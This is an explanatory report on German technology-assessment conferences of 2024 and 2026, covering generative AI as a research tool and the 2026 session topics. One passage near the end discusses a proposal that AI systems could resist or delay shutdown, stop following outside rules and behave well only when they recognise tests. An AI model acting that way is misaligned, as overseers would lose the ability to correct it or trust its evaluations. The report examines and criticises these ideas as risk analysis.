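Martina Philippi of Paderborn University gave a talk on explainable AI that covered AI both as a subject of TA and as a tool for it. Explainable AI is supposed to show people why a system reached a decision. Methods already existed in 2024, but they were made for developers and were of little help to a doctor, a patient or someone applying for a loan. In Philippi's view, TA must examine simpler explanations, because lay people can hardly check them and persuasive ones can manipulate. But if designed responsibly, such explanations could also help TA researchers involve citizens in their work.

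#### Eppler and Heil on generative AI as a tool

Wolfgang Eppler and Reinhard Heil of ITAS gave the workshop's first talk, on what generative AI would have to master to be useful in TA. The written version, *Generative KI für TA* (Generative AI for TA; Eppler and Heil 2025), starts from the demands of policy advice. Such advice must be traceable, coherent and free of discrimination, and advisers must disclose their sources and data. Eppler and Heil then discuss seven weaknesses of generative AI that they consider structural, meaning they expect them to persist as the technology develops.

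Most of the training data come from the internet and contain duplicates, contradictions, machine-generated text and gaps that users cannot see. Developers try to correct the resulting faults by training the model further on examples that people have rated, but this can overwrite what it learned earlier. A model may also rely on features that a person would consider irrelevant, such as a watermark in an image.

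A third weakness appears when a user's input contradicts what the model has learned. Nobody can predict which the model will follow, and it may adopt statements from a long input whether or not they are true. A TA adviser who gives a model an industry report might therefore get the industry's claims back as findings.

The argument most relevant to TA is that AI lags behind society, as Eppler and Heil conclude. A language model learns from a fixed body of text and does not go on learning from its conversations. Before a model can reflect a social change, people must write about it, developers must finalize the training data and the company must release the model. Eppler and Heil note that some chatbots can search the web. This shortens the delay, but a search cannot find changes that nobody has written about yet, and TA is supposed to notice changes at this early stage.

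They also doubt that a model can take part in a genuine dispute about truth. Following the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Robert Brandom, they argue that participants must be able to take another person's standpoint and must answer for what they say. Even a much more capable model might still not be answerable for its advice.

Their last two points, that generative AI lacks a realistic model of the world and reasons poorly, are less convincing today. As evidence they cite physical inconsistencies in videos made with OpenAI's Sora, and a river-crossing puzzle that a new OpenAI model got wrong after someone changed a detail. Both systems date from 2024, and later models reason far better, so poor reasoning was evidently not as structural as they believed.

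Eppler and Heil illustrate the practical side with horizon scanning, TAB's search for emerging topics. It begins with collecting information from the press, websites, scientific publications and interviews. AI tools can help here, but researchers have to check every literature overview for errors, invented sources and omissions. In the next steps, a model can group the material and suggest ideas. They find it most useful at the end, for turning notes into prose, making slides, correcting and translating.

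Some of the checks they demand are harder than others. Researchers can quickly spot an invented source, but to be sure that nothing important is missing, they have to repeat much of the search. The time saved is therefore likely to be smallest where researchers under pressure most hope for it.

Eppler and Heil would limit generative AI to supplying ideas and support. They also question a motive for using it, the fear of missing something, which they call academic FOMO. They think more information often adds little to understanding, and that researchers who leave reading, summarising and writing to machines may lose the skills that understanding depends on.

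#### From the workshop to written rules

Jutta Jahnel and colleagues from ITAS, TAB and ITA took a more practical approach and invited participants to compare their own experiences with the tools. Early experiments by other researchers had pointed to gains in efficiency, while TA studies had warned of risks. Some of the knowledge needed to weigh the two comes only from using the tools, and there was no time for systematic experiments. The group collected the participants' experiences on a whiteboard and used them as a basis for drafting guidelines.

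According to Dähms, Michael Nentwich of ITA thought such guidelines could require researchers to use only tools hosted in Europe and to document exactly how they used them. Only humans could be authors, and they would remain responsible for the content and its quality. The rules would need regular review. Nentwich also called for an NTA working group on the subject.

In November 2025, TAB issued its own guidelines on using generative AI in its scientific products, from conception to communication (TAB 2025). A month later, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, asked whether the field was getting a kind of "Thermomix", after the kitchen appliance that does nearly everything. TAB was still testing the tools in March 2026, when Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, reported on its experiments and the open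 problems.

Nomos published the conference book, *Wissenschaftliche Politikberatung in Krisenzeiten* (Scientific Policy Advice in Times of Crisis), in 2026. ITAS's publication list includes nine contributions to it, two of them on AI. In one, Eppler and Heil advise using generative AI only for ideas and support, and checking everything. The other continues the exchange of experiences from the workshop. Both are about AI as a tool and follow a chapter on what digital change could mean for policy advice.

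## What did the 2026 conference ask about artificial intelligence?

The twelfth NTA conference, in Regensburg from 21 to 23 September 2026, was the first devoted to AI. Its title was "Gesellschaftlicher Wandel durch KI? Wider die Orientierungslosigkeit" (Social Change through AI? Against Disorientation). About half of the planned sessions dealt with the use of AI in a particular field, such as health care or housing. Only one was mainly about dangers from the behaviour of AI systems themselves.

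### The organisers and their argument

The Institute for Social Research and Technology Assessment (IST) at OTH Regensburg, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria, hosted the conference with support from two of the university's centres, one for health sciences and technology and one for AI. OTH Regensburg's *Research Day 2026* (2026) mentions the reform of the university's research structures that only recently made the IST a formal institute. The institute's co-head, Karsten Weber, had spoken on computing or the limits of shaping technology at the network's conferences of 2006, 2010 and 2018.

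In NTA's call for papers, the organisers argue that AI has finally left the laboratory and is about to change every area of life. They write that people react with high hopes and deep worry, but above all with ignorance and uncertainty. They see citizens, companies and politicians as disoriented, which makes it harder to deal with AI rationally. They argue that these groups need plausible, well-founded pictures of the future that go beyond economic promises and dystopias, and that TA should help by supplying information and advice. The questions in the TATuP notice are whether AI can do what has been promised and who still understands it.

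The organisers cite no surveys or other evidence of this disorientation, and they leave open whether the technological disruption is real or only supposed. They also don't explain how to tell a well-founded picture of the future from one that is merely persuasive. This gap is serious because AI companies also offer pictures of the future and have far more money to spread them.

The organisers also note that people disagree about whether AI is part of digitalization or a phenomenon of its own. If it is a further stage of digitalization, TA researchers can largely reuse their studies of data protection, online platforms and algorithms, but they may need other methods if it is something new. The session proposals reflect both views. One compares AI-written software with the spreadsheet macros of earlier decades, while another starts from AI abilities that nobody explicitly programmed.

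### The programme

The June programme for the conference, OTH Regensburg's *Gesellschaftlicher Wandel durch KI?* (2026), lists 17 themed sessions. Sixteen have "KI" (AI) in the title and the other is about deepfakes, whereas no title mentioned AI in 2018. The programme was provisional, with no rooms for the sessions, no time for the panel discussion and three further slots that were optional, so the event itself may have differed.

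| Kind of question | Planned sessions |
|---|---|
| Use in a particular field | Software development, creative industries, health care, therapeutic professions, social work, NGOs, housing, autonomous mobility |
| Public trust | Deepfakes |
| Environment | AI-supported environmental monitoring |
| Religion and other social questions | Spirituality, the body, the social side of evaluation |
| Research and TA itself | AI as a research method, TA's normative orientation, criteria for assessing AI and robotics |
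| Behaviour of AI systems | AI risks "beyond the question of consciousness" |

Health and social care had the most space in the programme, with three sessions, one of the optional slots and a keynote by Diana Schneider of Fraunhofer ISI. Lars Adolph of Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health gave the opening keynote, on work. The call had also listed justice and law enforcement as a possible field, but it does not appear in any session title.

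Schneider and two colleagues proposed the session on therapeutic professions, which include psychotherapy, physiotherapy and nursing. AI is coming into use for tasks that people considered core skills of these professions only a few years ago, such as planning treatment or talking with patients. Some systems interact directly with patients. The three researchers think this raises particular questions where treatment depends on the relationship between professional and patient, and that the professions have only begun to discuss these questions. They planned three short talks and half an hour of discussion to find out which problems the professions share.

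#### Who decides what a sensor measures?

Martin Nestepny and Niklas Gudowsky-Blatakes of ITA proposed the session on environmental monitoring. Conservation agencies increasingly rely on drones, camera traps, satellites, microphones that record animal sounds, and traces of DNA in water, with AI to process the data. The two researchers argue that someone has to choose the categories and thresholds for these systems, which are often seen as neutral, and that these choices help determine what counts as a problem and which measures seem justified.

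The session's paper titles mention camera traps in the management of large predators. As a hypothetical example, an agency might permit the shooting of wolves once cameras have counted a certain number. The placing of the cameras and the software's error rate would then become political matters, and a shepherd's observations could count for less. The session was therefore about AI as a tool of environmental policy. No title mentions the electricity and water that AI itself consumes, although the session on criteria for AI and robotics was to include sustainability.

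#### Religion, a new subject for TA

Armin Grunwald and the Catholic theologian Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl wanted to find out what TA could contribute to the debate on AI and religion. They list many hopes and fears, including ones about tools that write sermons, avatars of the dead and artificial Jesus influencers. They cite one author who sees AI as a new god and another who sees it as an idol of the digital age. They concede that TA has produced hardly any projects or publications on the subject, which is why they opened the session to submissions. They asked for methods as well as case studies.

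#### AI as a tool or a rival

The organisers had also suggested discussing AI as a "tool or rival" for TA. AI as a tool was already a subject of the 2024 conference, and the session on AI as a research method continued that discussion. No session title mentions AI as a rival. But TA institutes will need a good answer if a ministry asks why it should wait a year for a study when a chatbot can give it a passable overview of a technology within minutes.

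Linda Nierling and Philipp Frey of ITAS were to lead a session on TA's normative orientation, meaning the values that should guide its work. In a May seminar talk, *Technology Assessment for the digital transformation*, Nierling (2026) had connected the risks of AI for society with how generative AI affects TA researchers' own practices. The field's purpose was in dispute long before AI. In *Eine kurze Geschichte der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (A Short History of Technology Assessment), Weber lists several unsettled questions, such as whether TA supports democracy or endangers it, and whether it is useful or only slows technical progress.

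### Deepfakes: 90 minutes on trust and abuse

Jutta Jahnel of ITAS and five colleagues from Karlsruhe, Tübingen and Kassel proposed the session on deepfakes, which can be images or sounds as well as videos. Maria Pawelec, one of the five, had pointed out at the 2021 conference that public debate linked deepfakes mainly to elections. The new proposal also covers politics and journalism, but the group considered sexualised deepfakes, which often target women and members of marginalised groups, an especially serious problem. They also wanted to ask whether deepfakes can be useful, for instance in art, satire or commemoration.

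OTH Regensburg prints their schedule:

- **Minutes 0 to 10.** The moderators introduce the topic.
- **Minutes 10 to 25.** Two or three speakers, perhaps from journalism, the police or a counselling service for victims, talk for five minutes each.
- **Minutes 25 to 65.** Participants watch real and AI-made clips side by side. In small groups they discuss what makes a clip credible and how society could respond to deepfakes, particularly sexualised ones.
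- **Minutes 65 to 90.** Everyone meets for a "fishbowl", a discussion among a few people in the middle of the room that members of the audience can join. The question is how institutions can restore trust and security when media may be manipulated or synthetic.

The exercise with the clips takes up 40 of the 90 minutes. It should work well for the question of trust, since people who have just mistaken a fake for a real recording will probably be more careful about their own judgement. But the clues they find may stop working, because developers keep improving the software that makes the fakes.

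The exercise fits sexualised deepfakes less well. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video is harmed even if every viewer knows the video is fake. Detection can help her prove the video is fake, but she also needs platforms to remove it and the police to find whoever made it. The proposal covers these needs through its speakers and discussion questions, though the small groups would have had to fit them in alongside the question of authenticity.

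The proposers could draw on current work at their institutes. ITAS's *News overview* (2026) lists a project in which potentially vulnerable people help develop strategies against abusive deepfakes. It also lists a TAB report on the risks and legal challenges of deepfakes.

### Software that nobody has checked

Johann Mooslechner of the company Synnotech proposed a session on "vibe coding", in which people describe what a program should do and let AI write the code. Staff without programming training can now quickly build a working application. Mooslechner sees this as a great opportunity, because people who know a job well can turn their knowledge directly into software, and professional developers have less routine work.

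He worries about what he calls "AI shadow IT". Shadow IT is software that employees use without their IT department's knowledge. In the AI version, the software is finished quickly and works at first, but nobody has properly tested, documented or secured it. For example, a clerk in a housing office might build a tool to sort applications for flats and then change jobs. Her colleagues would go on using it, though none of them would know how it ranks the applicants or where it stores their data.

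Mooslechner compares the result to a boomerang because the quick solution comes back later as a security, maintenance or legal problem. He points to two precedents. Office workers have long written their own Excel macros (small programs inside a spreadsheet), with similar consequences. Companies that outsourced their IT got short-term relief, but some had problems later because they had lost the knowledge to control their own systems. AI could speed up both patterns because it shortens the path from an idea to a running program.

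This proposal has the strongest empirical basis of the three discussed in detail here. Its sources include studies of developers' productivity, surveys of AI-assisted development and older research on spreadsheet errors. Mooslechner reads the early findings as mixed. AI can raise productivity and helps with clearly defined tasks, but it seems to amplify an organisation's existing skills and weaknesses. A beginner may see only that the code runs, because judging whether it fits the surrounding system takes experience.

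The productivity studies date quickly, however. One measured the effect of AI tools from early 2025, and coding models have become much more capable since then. Better models will presumably write fewer faulty programs, but they will also lead more people to write programs, and someone at the housing office must still be responsible for the clerk's tool. Mooslechner's best question is therefore what rules an organisation must set so that speed does not come before quality, security and responsibility. He also wanted to discuss whether senior developers will end up checking and integrating code that others have generated.

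### Judging AI by its effects

Michael Boronowsky and Bert Droste-Franke of the research institute IQIB ask whether it matters for risk management if an AI can become conscious. They think the main risks can be analysed without an answer. Using their framework, "Funktionale Realität des Seins" (Functional Reality of Being, FRS), an analyst would examine what a system does: which stable patterns its behaviour shows, what effects these have, and whether the effects are reversible.

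They apply this to three kinds of risk. The first is that large AI systems develop abilities nobody explicitly programmed, including "self-models". These are stable patterns in which a system describes itself and acts accordingly. When such a pattern conflicts with outside rules, the system may stop following those rules strictly.

The second risk is persistence. Boronowsky and Droste-Franke compare AI systems to genes, which spread without intending to. They argue that AI systems, even without a will to survive, could develop or support strategies that in practice evade or delay restriction, replacement or shutdown. A self-model, an optimisation process and pressure from the situation could together produce behaviour that amounts to resistance.

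The third risk is that organisations become dependent on the AI they use. They rebuild their procedures around a system, hand over knowledge to it and let the alternatives disappear. If they later discover a serious fault, going back may be too difficult or expensive.

#### Does the argument hold?

Setting consciousness aside makes sense for this purpose, because a system that blocks its own shutdown gives its operators the same problem whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness would matter if the question were whether people can wrong a machine by switching it off.

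Boronowsky and Droste-Franke give no evidence in the proposal for their claim about resistance. They name no system, experiment or incident and cite no studies, although AI safety researchers had already reported such behaviour in staged tests. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the claim describes observed or expected behaviour. Phrases such as "under certain conditions" leave out the conditions themselves, which a risk manager would need to know.

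Several central terms also lack a definition:

- **Self-model.** Any chatbot can describe itself as a helpful assistant. The proposal gives no test for when such a description actually guides what the system does.
- **Stable pattern.** It is unclear how often, or in how many different situations, a behaviour must occur to count.
- **Reversible.** Almost any change can be undone with enough time and money. An analyst would need to know how much of each is acceptable, and who pays.

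The analogy with genes is also incomplete. Genes persist because organisms copy them and some copies do better than others. The AI counterpart might be that companies keep and develop the models customers like, but Boronowsky and Droste-Franke do not spell this out.

The same effect can have different causes. If a hospital tries to switch off a faulty planning system and fails, the system may have interfered with the shutdown, or the staff may no longer know how to plan without it. The first case calls for technical safeguards and better tests, the second for trained staff and a fallback procedure. An analysis of effects alone would not show which of these the hospital needs.

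An AI system's inner workings also matter for predicting its effects, even if consciousness does not. A system may behave well during tests because it is safe, or because it has learned to recognise tests. Its effects look the same in either case until someone puts it to real use, and by then they may be hard to reverse.

The part about organisations is the most convincing because it requires no assumptions about what AI systems want or how they see themselves. It also resembles the dependence on contractors in Mooslechner's proposal. Reversibility is a practical criterion for TA as well, because an agency can ask before buying a system how it would manage without it. Boronowsky and Droste-Franke put the rest forward for discussion and invited suggestions on how to measure the actions of AI systems and analyse reversibility. The framework depends on the answers to these questions, which are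 the right ones to ask.

### Use in particular fields or risks from AI itself?

Of the 17 themed sessions, eight were on fields where AI is used and only this one was mainly about how AI systems behave, but a third of its proposal concerns organisations. The workshop on autonomous mobility may have touched on the subject, since a vehicle can itself make dangerous mistakes. The harm from deepfakes and unchecked software comes largely from people who abuse AI or neglect their duties. None of the four keynotes was announced as a talk on risks from AI systems. Two were on work and the social professions, and the other two were on the openTA portal and the history of TA.

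This emphasis suits TA's usual clients, the ministries and parliaments that have to decide on AI in clinics and welfare offices, and TA researchers know these fields. Going field by field works less well for risks that would affect every field at once. If capable systems do evade restrictions, hospitals, housing companies and transport operators will have the same problem, and none of them can solve it alone.

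The institutes do study severe risks outside the conference. In 2026 TAB published a report on the security risks of combining AI with biotechnology. According to ITAS, the report found limited evidence but still called for precautions. No session title in Regensburg mentions that subject, though the conference book may cover it. The book of the 2024 conference took about two years, so this one may not appear until 2028. That is a long wait in a field where studies from early 2025 already look old.

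### A separate session on defence research

The call ends with an invitation to a session not directly about AI. It covered the "Zeitenwende" (turning point), the German term for the change in security policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and what the debate on defence and arms means for universities and TA. The organisers point to opposite developments in two German states. Bavaria, where the conference took place, passed a law in 2024 to promote the armed forces, while the government of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern was planning a passage in its higher education law that could be read as a "peace clause".

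According to NTA, the topic is controversial, and taking a position on it is even more so. The organisers therefore asked for five-minute statements, followed by a joint discussion, to start a debate within the field. TATuP had already devoted an issue to TA and future warfare that year. The June timetable does not list the session, but it could have taken place in one of the two open slots for mixed contributions.

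The organisers do not explain why a position is so difficult, but the 2018 debate about whether to observe or join in suggests a reason: a TA researcher who helps the army design a weapon, rather than just explaining its consequences to parliament, takes on the army's goals.
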